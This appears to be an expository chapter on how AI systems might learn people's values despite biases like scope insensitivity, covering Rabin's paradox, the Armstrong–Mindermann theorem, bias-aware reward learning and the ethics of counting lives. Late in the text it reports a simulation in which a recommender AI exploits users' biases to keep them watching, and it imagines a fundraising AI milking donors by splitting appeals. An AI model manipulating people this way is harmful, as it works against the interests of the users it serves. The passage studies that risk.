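Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility*, argue that refusing small bets is consistent with expected utility, and that the paradox arises only at levels of risk aversion economists do not find in practice. The logarithmic example fits this, since someone with that utility function would stop refusing the small bet once they owned $1,100. But Rabin's argument does not require people to refuse a small bet at every level of wealth. Under expected utility, someone who refuses a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever they own less than $350,000 must, at $340,000, also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670. This holds even if the value of a dollar stops falling above $350,000.

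Cox and Sadiraj object that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on total wealth. In their example, someone whose utility depends on gains and losses would refuse the $100/$110 bet at any level of wealth but would risk $1,680 to gain $3,412. They also dispute Rabin and Thaler's (2001) view, in *Anomalies*, that loss aversion is a key part of the solution. If people were cautious enough in choices involving only gains, any theory in which the value of gains flattens would face a similar paradox, and loss aversion would not help.

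A learner doesn't need to settle this dispute. People's refusal of the small bet isn't evidence that the value of money to them has an upper limit, whether they would accept the bet if they were richer or don't judge it by total wealth at all.

### Acting for one person or for thousands

An AI that manages one person's savings has some reason to copy that person's caution. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes proxy agents, which represent their users and should defer to their attitudes to risk. But people's attitudes to small and large stakes are often inconsistent, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma noted in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, a talk at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. Expected utility theory rules out the inconsistency but gives no grounds for choosing which attitude to correct. In Rabin's example the choice seems easy because refusing to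 risk $1,000 for $1 million looks absurd, but that judgement does not follow from the theorem.

Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?*, points out that risks look different in aggregate when an AI acts for many people. Thoma describes a "moral proxy problem", which arises when it is unclear whether an artificial agent stands in for an individual user or for its designers or regulators. An individual may reasonably be cautious about a single gamble, while a regulator has to consider the combined result of thousands.

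Suppose an AI accepts the $100/$110 bet for 10,000 people, with a separate coin flip for each, and splits the total equally. The average gain is $5 a person, and the chance that the group loses money is about one in a million. If one coin flip decided every bet, sharing would not reduce the risk, and the group would lose $1 million half the time. But each person would still lose only $100, and most people value sums that small nearly in proportion to their size.

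Someone who receives $10 million will spend most of it on things they hardly need, but if 10,000 people receive $1,000 each, they can all spend it on something fairly urgent. So the limit on what money can do for one person is no reason for an AI to put the same limit on the value of a gain it spreads over thousands of people.

### Why a curve for money is no guide to lives

Each extra dollar is worth less to a person because they spend money on their most urgent needs first. Saving lives doesn't lose value in this way, because each life belongs to a different person. The 200,000th person rescued has not benefited from the earlier rescues, and would lose as much by dying as the first person would.

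Saving many lives is more like giving $1,000 to each of many people than giving a large sum to one person. The total benefit grows roughly in proportion to the number of recipients, even though money has diminishing value for each of them. If a learner inferred that someone's utility of money was logarithmic and then used a logarithm for lives, it would be applying one person's spending priorities to a case in which every unit benefits a different person. The value of saving lives may still diminish for other reasons, but a learner would need separate evidence for them.

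The diminishing value of money affects surveys that price lives or birds in dollars, because each further dollar someone gives away is a bigger sacrifice. But the effect is too small to explain the bird survey's results. If a household with $50,000 and logarithmic utility valued every bird equally and would pay $80 to save 2,000, it would pay about $7,400 to save 200,000. That is a little less than the $8,000 that strict proportionality implies, but far more than the survey's average of $88.

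A dislike of risk itself is more likely to carry over from money to lives. Someone who counts every life equally could still prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a 51 per cent chance of saving 2,000. A learner trained only on this person's choices between gambles might fit a flattening curve and infer that they cared less about the second thousand. Alaoui and Penta's distinction is a reason to ask about choices without risk as well, such as how much of something else the person would give up to save 2,000 people instead of 1,000. The answers would be better evidence of how the person values the lives, and the choices between gambles would help to show how much risk they want an AI to take.

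## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a preference from a bias

A learner with enough data on someone's choices can predict what they will do next, but may still be unable to infer what they want. People's choices depend on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) turns this observation into a theorem. It describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person would do in each situation. Skill, forgetfulness, bad arithmetic and bias are all part of the planner. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that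 a person with that reward function and that planner would behave exactly as π specifies.

The learner in this set-up already has the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. The theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible.

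The proof uses a planner p that produces the policy π whatever reward function R it receives, so p(R) = π for every R. A person who offers $80 to save birds could love birds, hate them or not care about them, as long as the planner turns each attitude into an $80 offer. Computer scientists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems because they show that a method can't succeed without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

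### Two readings of the bird survey

The bird survey shows that the problem arises even with believable planners, not just with implausible ones that ignore what the person wants.

In reading A, people's planners are sound, so they offer what the birds are worth to them, and saving n birds is worth c(1 − e^(−n/500)), which is already close to its ceiling, c, at 2,000 birds. In reading B, every bird is worth the same, but the planner responds only to about n^0.02, the power that fits the survey. In the table, c is $82 and B's offers are $67 × n^0.02.

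| Birds saved | Survey average | Reading A | Reading B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | $80 | $80 | $78 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $82 | $82 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $82 | $86 |

Both readings come within $6 of every average, and the answers varied too much from person to person for anyone to distinguish the two readings using this survey.

Suppose an AI must choose between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 10 per cent chance of saving 200,000. An AI that has learned reading A values the certain option at 0.98c and the gamble at 0.1c, so it saves the 2,000. An AI that has learned reading B compares 2,000 birds with an expected 20,000 and takes the gamble. Whichever reading is true, an AI that acts on the other loses about nine-tenths of the expected value it could have achieved.

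Watching people face the same gamble would not show which reading is correct. Under reading A, they take the certain 2,000 because they value it more. Under reading B, they make the same choice because 200,000^0.02 is only about 10 per cent larger than 2,000^0.02, which is far too little to make up for a 90 per cent chance of saving nothing. The AI acts differently from these people under reading B because it adopts their reward function but not their planner.

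A much larger survey might show which curve the offers follow, since $82 and $86 differ, but it would show only the curve's shape. Even if the offers matched reading A's formula exactly, a defender of linear value could propose a planner that flattens numbers by the same formula. The two accounts would then agree about every observable choice.

Inconsistent answers don't solve this problem either. The students in the grant experiment contradicted themselves, but a learner could explain their answers without treating any of them as mistaken. It could fit a reward function that depends on the question, so that students really do care about proportions when they see one treatment and about lives when they see three. That is an implausible account of what anyone wants, but rejecting it requires assuming that the value of a life doesn't depend on how many treatments are on the questionnaire. The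 learner can't get that assumption from the students' answers.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner following this rule could end up with something absurd. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Given the policy, three pairs need hardly any extra code:

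- A planner that always produces π, with a reward function of zero everywhere. The shopper wants nothing and writes "$80" like a machine printing a receipt.
- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else. The shopper is perfectly rational and wants to write "$80" for its own sake.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function. The shopper hates writing "$80" and gets every decision wrong.

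Running any compatible planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These three pairs add only a line or two to it, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. A sensible account must also specify details such as how weakly people respond to differences in numbers, and in which kinds of question. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that the planner and reward function together contain more information than the policy, so some of it has to come from outside the behaviour.

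We can't even use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner reverse it back adds only a few characters to the program. Readings A and B are hard to distinguish for much the same reason. A formula that flattens numbers has to appear in either the reward function or the planner, and moving it hardly changes the program's length.

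Part of this argument is unproven. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also offer the claim that sensible pairs are complex only as a conjecture. Simplicity seems to work for physicists when they divide what they observe into laws and starting conditions, but the choice of division matters more for an AI. Two divisions of the same behaviour can give it opposite objectives, while a physicist gets the same history from any two divisions that imply it.

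The regret of an AI that learns from behaviour alone is the gap between the best result it could have achieved, by the person's true reward function, and the result it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards, by which some reward function makes the AI's regret at least half the worst possible, whatever the AI does. Let R be the reward function with the widest range between its best and worst results. Behaviour alone rules out neither R nor −R. Under R, the AI's regret is the distance from its own result up to the best one. Under −R, it is the distance from its own result down to the worst. The two distances add up to the whole range, so at least one of them is half the range or more.

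### More ratings, experiments and looking inside

The same ambiguity affects the paired comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another as β(v₁ − v₂) + η, where v₁ and v₂ are the values the rater would give the answers after careful thought, β is how much the rater attends to the difference, and η is a habitual leaning towards one answer. For any values and any levels of attention, some set of leanings reproduces the ratings. Suppose that nine times out of ten, a rater picks a plan to save 200,000 birds over a plan to save 2,000, so the log-odds are about 2.2. With no leaning, the difference in value could be 2.2 if β = 1, or 220 if β = 0.01. The difference could also be zero, with η = 2.2 because the rater habitually picks the bigger number. Collecting more ratings or training a larger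 reward model does not remove the ambiguity.

Experiments can do better than observation alone, at least for some biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) model a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results. If the user misperceives results in a fixed way, an observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish that user from an unbiased one in a different environment. For example, someone who overlooks a quarter of the successes of an option that works 80 per cent of the time behaves just like an attentive user whose option works 60 per cent of the time. Confirmation bias is easier to expose because it depends on what the user already believes. The observer can make the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives it up, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias discounts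 the failures and keeps choosing it.

That test can fail when a distortion is fixed, and scope insensitivity may well be fixed if people underweight differences in number in much the same way whatever they believe about birds. The researchers also defined in advance the two types of user that the test compares, and they defined one type as biased.

Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that reward functions that fit the same behaviour can imply different behaviour in a new environment, so experiments may rule some of them out. Some predictions hold under every remaining reward function. For instance, under both Reading A and Reading B, saving 200,000 birds is better than saving 2,000 when both attempts are equally likely to succeed.

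A learner might also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls when her opponent, Bob, bets confidently. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his manner that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Similarly, if a brain scan showed that a shopper never considered the number of birds, it would be hard to maintain that the shopper had weighed 200,000 birds and found them worth $88. But reading a scan this way requires first knowing which brain activity represents the number and which represents caring. Even then, the scan would not show what the shopper would have offered after taking the number into account.

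### Methods that learn biases and preferences together

Several groups have built or studied methods that infer what people want while allowing for their mistakes. These methods avoid the theorem by making assumptions, which also determine how each method would treat scope insensitivity.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) specifies in advance which mistakes people can make. People in its model may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. For example, they may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The learner infers which combinations of preferences, beliefs and discounting best explain a series of choices. In one example, someone eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A learner that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, but the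 paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

This model's list of possible human mistakes does not include scope insensitivity, so it would attribute flat valuations to preference or random noise. Adding scope insensitivity to the list would not be enough to tell it apart from a preference. Behaviour can reveal temptation, because people set out for the café and end up with a doughnut. But someone who has flat values and plans soundly behaves the same as someone who has linear values and a planning bias that flattens them. The learner's odds between these two explanations would therefore stay wherever the researchers had set them at the start.

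Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to do without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to learn the planner from simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but under that assumption alone, someone who maximises a reward R still looks exactly like someone who minimises −R. So they also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the learner already knows what people want in some of the tasks. They scored each method by letting an AI pursue the inferred reward function and measuring how much of the available reward it obtained.

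| What the learner does | Average share of available reward |
| --- | --- |
| Assumes people are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes people are optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row predicted behaviour well. When the simulated people had no bias, it predicted 72.4 per cent of their moves on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that started from an optimal planner. But it learned almost nothing about what people wanted, as we would expect from the theorem.

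A learner that starts from an optimal planner would lean towards reading A, because flat answers need no correction if the value itself is flat. Using tasks with known rewards would require cases where somebody already knows how much people value large numbers of lives. Researchers could instead try paying people a fixed sum per item in a game, measuring how badly they handle large numbers, and applying the same correction to lives. But Shah and colleagues think people are likely to have different biases in different tasks. Someone who adds up prize money correctly may still picture a single bird when asked about 200,000 birds.

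Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, list scope insensitivity as an irrationality. They model it and loss aversion with one formula, in which the person plans as if each gain r were log(1 + r) and each loss were −c log(1 + |r|). A learner that knows the formula can undo it and recover the unflattened reward. It would then arrive at something like reading B, but only because the researchers put the logarithm in the planner. If they had put it in the reward function, the same person would count as rational. The formula also rises too steeply to fit the bird survey. If each bird is one unit of reward, it implies that people who offer $80 for 2,000 birds will offer about $128 for 200,000.

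In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the learner's initial guess. Knowing the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even when the learner was wrong about its strength. Most biases could make people's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality would, because biased people's behaviour varied more with what they wanted. The formula for scope insensitivity and loss aversion was the only one that never made inference easier. The study used only simulated people because experimenters can't check an inference about what real people want without assuming something about their biases.

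*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that mistakes fade with experience. In one version, the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the best action, but in general nothing more. Someone who always saves 200,000 birds rather than 2,000 may think it a hundred times better or only slightly better. In another version, the person still chooses somewhat randomly after learning, but is more likely to pick better options, with probabilities given by a known formula. The observer can then estimate how much better one option is than another from how often the person picks each.

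Either way, whatever remains after enough practice counts as preference. That is a poor assumption for scope insensitivity, because a household that sends $80 to save birds gets hardly any feedback to learn from and will probably never find out how many birds drowned. If its gifts stayed flat for 20 years, a learner that treated them as a guide to value would settle on reading A.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to comparisons in chatbot training when the rater's choice is more likely to reflect a cognitive bias. A language model estimates the probability D that a choice is biased, and training gives that choice a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))), where θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. In one test, three-quarters of the training examples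 favoured the biased answer. The model trained with these weights gave the correct answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for a model trained with equal weights.

The assumption is in the answer key. Some of the questions resemble the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Probability theory shows that this judgment is wrong, but no such rule gives the correct price for saving 200,000 birds. Horter and colleagues mention that scope insensitivity can distort ratings, but anyone writing an answer key for it would first have to choose between readings A and B.

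Their method also needs some unbiased choices to learn from. If the judge gave almost no weight to any flat answer in the bird survey, the method would have little evidence of how steep the curve should be. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, and reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. Experiments on scope insensitivity show that people's answers are flat and sometimes inconsistent, but don't establish which curve is right.

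An AI that models people's biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that recommend videos. One had information on both what users enjoyed and which tricks worked on them, and its only objective was to get videos watched to the end. It succeeded about 77 per cent of the time and left users worse off than if they had done something else. Another system picked the video each user would like best. Users watched to the end about 46 per cent of the time and were better off. A fundraising AI that learned how little the size of a rescue affects donations could similarly split one large rescue into many small appeals and collect $80 for each.

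### Do people agree about what counts as a mistake?

People work out each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. If a man looks for his glasses while wearing them, people assume he has forgotten they are on his face, not that he enjoys looking for them. The argument above may therefore seem too general to matter in practice.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree. But since the theorem applies to human observers too, they argue that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. *Normative assumptions* describes these as distinguishing between planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy. One example it gives is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. Gorman and Armstrong compare normative assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. One label might be that someone red in the face and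 shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

Assumptions that nearly everyone shares are enough to rule out the explanations that the shopper wants nothing or hates writing "$80". They would probably also be enough to identify many everyday mistakes. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain why a simulated diner had walked towards the café and stopped for a doughnut, they rated temptation highest, much as the model had inferred.

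But there is no such agreement about the bird survey. Yudkowsky thinks the respondents neglected the number of birds, while Amiran and Hagen show that otherwise standard preferences could produce equally flat answers. The public may be just as divided, since Erlandsson's participants split almost evenly between treating 4 patients out of 4 and treating 6 out of 100. The theorem's proof relies on planners that nobody would accept, but thoughtful people defend both reading A and reading B.

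A learner could ask people which of their answers were mistakes, but it would have to decide whose judgement to trust and when. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational response to a famous pair of gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong later proposed using people's preferences about their own preferences to choose among normative assumptions.

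Two fairly modest assumptions would help in the bird example. If a learner assumes that the value of a bird doesn't depend on how many options people see at once, it can treat side-by-side comparisons as evidence that the flat curve is partly an error. If it also assumes that an answer given without considering the number of birds is no evidence of how much that number matters, it has good reason not to copy the curve. Neither assumption implies that the 200,000th bird matters as much as the first. That is a moral claim, which a learner could not derive even from a complete account of how people make mistakes.

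## Should the value of saving lives be proportional at ordinary scales?

According to one moral argument, saving 1,000 strangers is worth very nearly 1,000 times as much as saving one, at the numbers donors and charities usually deal with. The argument doesn't assume that value adds up linearly at every scale, so its conclusion would still hold if each additional life added less value, or even if total value had a ceiling.

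The argument has three premises:

1. Each stranger's life matters equally, so exchanging one stranger for another makes no difference to how good a rescue is.
2. A stranger's life matters apart from the helper's feelings. A rescue is just as good if the helper feels nothing.
3. The number of strangers anyone can save is tiny beside the number alive. Even 100,000 people are only one in 80,000 of the world's population.

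Together, the first two premises suggest that the value of a rescue depends on how many people survive, not on who they are or who helped them. We can therefore plot value against the number of people alive as a single curve. A rescue moves the world only a tiny distance along that curve, and a short enough piece of a smooth curve is almost a straight line.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that 8 billion people will be alive whatever a rescuer does, and that the value of N people being alive is ln N. Saving k more people is then worth ln(1 + k/8 billion), which is almost exactly k/8 billion when k is small. Saving 100,000 people is worth 99,999.4 times as much as saving one.

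The result is very different if the logarithm applies to the number of lives the rescuer has saved. The count then starts from zero, and saving k people is worth ln(1 + k). The table gives the value of a rescue under each assumption, as a multiple of the value of saving one person.

| Lives saved | Logarithm of everyone alive | Logarithm of lives this rescuer has saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
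| 100,000 | 99,999.4 | 16.6 |
| 10 million | 9.99 million | 23.3 |
| 1 billion | 942 million | 29.9 |

A ceiling on the total value of lives changes little at ordinary scales. If the value of N people is N/(N + 8 billion), a world of 8 billion people is already halfway to the ceiling, yet saving 100,000 people is still worth 99,999.4 times as much as saving one.

The same reasoning applies to the bird survey. Suppose 8.3 million of the flyway's 8.5 million waterfowl are safe in any case, and value grows with the logarithm of the total number of birds. A household that would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds should pay about $7,900 to save 200,000. The average answer for 200,000 birds was $88. Diminishing value in the total can't explain that, and neither can a ceiling, unless the curve happens to bend sharply within a few thousand birds of the present total.

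Sharp bends in the value of saving lives are possible, but not knowing exactly where they are makes them matter less. Suppose something valuable is lost if the world's population falls below a threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of 10 million people around the present total. Saving k people then has a k in 10 million chance of preventing that loss, so the expected value is still proportional to k.

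Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a more general result about theories on which the value of a world is not a sum of amounts contributed by each individual. One example is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by average welfare. They show that many such theories rank options as some additive theory would, provided that the choice leaves enough individuals unaffected. How many is enough depends on the options, so the result doesn't guide choices that affect most people.

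Proportional value also doesn't require treating every benefit alike. Tarsney and Thomas show that various egalitarian theories converge with prioritarianism, which adds up people's welfare but gives more weight to gains for the badly off. On such a view, saving 100 famine victims could be worth more than giving 100 comfortable people the same number of extra years, but saving 200 famine victims would still be worth about twice as much as saving 100.

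The argument fails where the group that matters is small. Saving the last 50 pandas is worth more than saving 50 out of 100,000, because it also saves the species. Someone who cares about the survival of a particular village has a similar reason to look at proportions. But the students' preference for small refugee camps is hard to defend this way. If value were logarithmic in each camp's own population, saving 4,500 people in the camp of 11,000 would be worth about 29 times as much as saving 4,500 in the camp of 250,000, only because the first camp is smaller.

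### Yudkowsky's case for multiplying

Yudkowsky's slogan for decisions about lives is "shut up and multiply", by which he means calculating instead of trusting how each option feels. In *One Life Against the World* (2007), he recalls turning a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment. The euphoria lasted into the night and felt as good as a major scientific insight. He thinks saving one life probably feels as good as saving the whole world, which would make the feeling useless for telling the two apart.

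Yudkowsky grants that one life has unimaginably high value, and holds that two lives have twice as much. In his example, a train is approaching two deaf children asleep on a railway line. A rescuer drags one of them clear, then stops for a drink, explaining that he has already done an unimaginably good deed. Yudkowsky sees no difference between this rescuer and a philanthropist who spends $10 million on curing a disease that affects 100 people, when the money has the same chance of curing a disease that kills 10,000.

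Yudkowsky also considers why the difference between one life and many might not be obvious. People may think that someone who saves one life and someone who saves the world fulfil the same duty. They may also be judging character, and saving six billion people doesn't make anyone six billion times as virtuous. For either reason, people's approval of a rescuer could reasonably stay about the same however many lives were saved. A learner that trains on this approval would be wrong to treat it as a measure of the rescue's value.

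Yudkowsky also argues from consistency. Someone with $100 could put $20 into each of five efforts that save 5,000 lives apiece, or put it all into one effort that saves 50,000. If the value of each effort followed the bird survey's power law, n^0.02, the five small efforts would together be worth nearly five times as much as the large one, though they save half as many people.

This is a good objection to valuing each rescue separately on a flat curve and adding up the results. It doesn't show that value is proportional to the number of lives saved, because someone with a logarithmic curve for the total number of survivors would also choose to save the 50,000. Applying the curve to a running total removes the inconsistency, but it makes value nearly proportional only if the total is everyone alive, rather than the number of lives the donor has saved.

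Yudkowsky also thinks the value of saving one life shouldn't depend at all on how many other people exist, which implies that the value of saving lives stays proportional to their number, however large that number gets. A learner can follow his advice about the railway line without adopting this stronger view.

### Why treasure boredom and correct scope insensitivity?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, challenges Yudkowsky by asking how much you would pay to see a film once and to see it 100 times, and then how much you would pay to save one stranger and to save 100. In both cases, most people say they would pay far less than 100 times as much for the larger number. We call this boredom for the film and scope insensitivity for the strangers.

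Yudkowsky wants to correct scope insensitivity, but he counts boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities most worth preserving. He suggests that without boredom, a civilisation might spend eternity replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game it had found. Dai asks what justifies treating boredom and scope insensitivity so differently. Dai points out that the brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other contexts, and that scope insensitivity starts with numbers as low as two. Scope insensitivity could therefore be an adaptation, as boredom is, rather than a failure to multiply.

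Dai proposes that an argument for valuing lives linearly, and apart from our feelings, should not work equally well for films. Some arguments fail this test. For example, if strangers' lives must be valuable because we feel good about saving them, then watching films must also be valuable apart from our enjoyment, because we feel good about that too.

The argument from the world's population distinguishes saving lives from watching a film, even if value follows a square-root curve in both cases. Someone who has never seen the film starts at zero, so 100 viewings are worth √100, or 10, times as much as one. But a rescuer starts with 8 billion people already alive, so saving 100 people is worth 100 times as much as saving one, to within a millionth.

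As with money, it also matters who benefits. Saving 100 strangers is more like showing the film once to each of 100 people than showing it repeatedly to one person, which is closer to saving the same stranger 100 times.

Both replies assume that the value of a rescue lies in what happens to the people rescued. For someone who values rescues only for the satisfaction they bring, saving 100 strangers is like watching a film 100 times, and losing interest in the rescues is no more of an error than losing interest in the film. Dai's comparison therefore doesn't defeat the argument for proportional value, but it shows that the argument relies heavily on the premise that lives matter apart from the helper's feelings.

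### Multiplying up and dividing down

Dai's other challenge began with a murder case that fascinated many LessWrong readers but didn't interest Dai. Dai and Yudkowsky had both noticed that people's concern for millions isn't proportional to their concern for one person. Yudkowsky multiplied his concern for an individual by the size of the population and came to care enormously about humanity. Dai started from a limited concern for humanity and concluded that it made little sense to care much about one individual in the news. Dai asks why we should derive our values from our strong response to one person's suffering when our weak response to mass suffering is equally human.

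Suppose a donor would give $100 to save one child and $200 to save a million. A learner could make these answers consistent with linear aggregation in either direction:

| | Value of one child | Value of a million children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the donor says | $100 | $200 |
| Multiplying up | $100 | $100 million |
| Dividing down | $0.0002 | $200 |

We can't determine which is right from consistency alone. *On expected utility, part 2* points out that maximising expected utility makes our choices consistent but doesn't determine what is "worth it". The donor could keep both answers, since $100 × n^0.05 is a valid function that fits them. We also need the moral premises to call that curve a mistake.

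Multiplying up and dividing down both make a million children worth a million times as much as one, so an AI with a fixed rescue budget would choose the same rescues either way. The two methods differ by a factor of 500,000 in how much of anything else an AI should give up to save a child. An AI that divided down would refuse to spend a cent of the donor's money to save 49 children. If the donor had savings of $50,000, an AI that multiplied up would spend all of it on the first 500 children, and would spend more if it could.

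One reason to trust the answer about one child more is that people can picture one child, but few can picture a million, so the $200 is probably weak evidence of how much the number matters to the donor. The donor may also have set aside only $200 for charity, in which case $200 divided by a million is a minimum value for a child, not an estimate. Still, $100 may be too high a value for one child, since it could include the warm glow of giving or be the smallest gift the donor thinks respectable. Some people also report wanting to care more about strangers but not wanting to care less, which might be a reason to favor the higher value per child.

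### What the victims stand to lose

Dividing down leaves out the children's own point of view. A child loses no less by dying when 999,999 others are also in danger. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), the philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point against John Taurek, who had argued in 1977 that we need not save five strangers rather than one. Parfit replied that the one stranger would lose as much as any of the five, but the five together would lose more.

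Taurek objected that nobody suffers the sum of several people's pains. Parfit replied that suffering can add up even if nobody feels the total. A person can judge that having 50 minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine, although the headaches never combine into a migraine. If 50 different people each have one headache about as bad as these, the total suffering is about as great as when one person has all 50.

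This supports proportional value, but it doesn't determine how much a helper must give up. Parfit accepts that people may give some priority to themselves. Someone could perhaps save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but not their own umbrella. Parfit calls such permissions agent-relative, because they apply only to the person whose arm is at stake. A bystander who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything themselves, ought to save the life.

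The donor who gives $200 for a million children may be using this kind of permission to keep their money, without believing that a child's life is worth a fiftieth of a cent. If so, a learner that took the gift as a measure of what children's lives are worth to the donor would underestimate it, because the donor was also giving priority to their own interests. This mistake would matter most when an AI chose between strangers' lives and strangers' smaller interests, since the donor's permission to favor themselves doesn't apply there.

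### Does treating people equally mean counting them?

Parfit thought that more people count for more because each person counts for one. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that this doesn't follow. Suppose you can save either Al or both Bob and Cait, and each of them prefers to survive. Under majority rule, you must save Bob and Cait. Under unanimity rule, each person has a veto, so you may save either Al or the other two. Both rules are anonymous, meaning it makes no difference who holds which preference, so both treat people as equals.

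We need another principle, which Muñoz calls responsiveness, to get from treating people equally to counting them. It says that when two options are tied, adding one person to either side breaks the tie. Majority rule satisfies this principle, unlike unanimity rule. Muñoz conjectures that no theory-neutral argument can settle whether the numbers count.

If that is right, a learner can't conclude from impartiality alone that flat valuations are mistaken. The argument from the world's population works only if value rises smoothly with the number of survivors, which Taurek would reject. But Taurek's view doesn't support the flat curve either. As Muñoz reads him, you may not save only Bob when you could save Cait as well without any further sacrifice. So even on Taurek's view, a plan that saves 200,000 people is better than one that saves only 2,000 of the same people, though his view provides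 no measure of how much better. Most people do seem to think the numbers matter, since they nearly always choose the larger of two rescues when nothing else differs. For these people, the assumption that value rises smoothly is a modest one for a learner to make.

### Caring about one's own contribution

Someone could accept all of this about the value of lives and still care mainly about their own part in saving them. Their concern might level off after the first few thousand people they rescued, and that wouldn't be a mistake in arithmetic. In *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, a dialogue about cases like this, one speaker argues that turning down an option that is better for others is a choice about yourself and your preferences, not about trying to help. That describes the preference accurately, but it doesn't show that people shouldn't have it.

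*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) examines what follows from such preferences. In one case, Jon can join the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, his help saves six more people and 14 still die. If it is mild, his help saves two more and one dies. Someone who always prefers to make a bigger difference would hope for the severe landslide. That wish is harmless because Jon doesn't control landslides, but under uncertainty a similar preference can lead people to choose worse options.

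Greaves and colleagues give an example with a coin toss, which works as follows if we measure goodness in survivors:

| Survivors | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 22 |

Suppose a fair coin determines how many people survive without a rescuer's help: 10 on heads and none on tails. Plan A saves 10 people either way, so 20 survive on heads and 10 on tails. Plan B saves nobody on heads and 22 people on tails, so 10 survive on heads and 22 on tails. Each plan gives an even chance that only 10 people survive, but otherwise B leaves two more survivors than A, so anyone who cares only about how many people survive should choose B. A rescuer whose utility is the square root of the number of lives they save would choose A, the worse plan, because its expected utility is √10, or about 3.2, while B's is half of √22, or about 2.3.

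The problem gets worse when several agents think this way. Suppose each of two agents can either save two people for certain, while causing harm as bad as half a death, or take a gamble that saves four people or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. With the same square-root utility, both agents choose the safe option, and together they achieve the equivalent of three lives saved. If both had gambled, they would have saved four for certain. An AI that ran as thousands of copies, each keeping its own tally of lives saved, could repeatedly lose lives this way.

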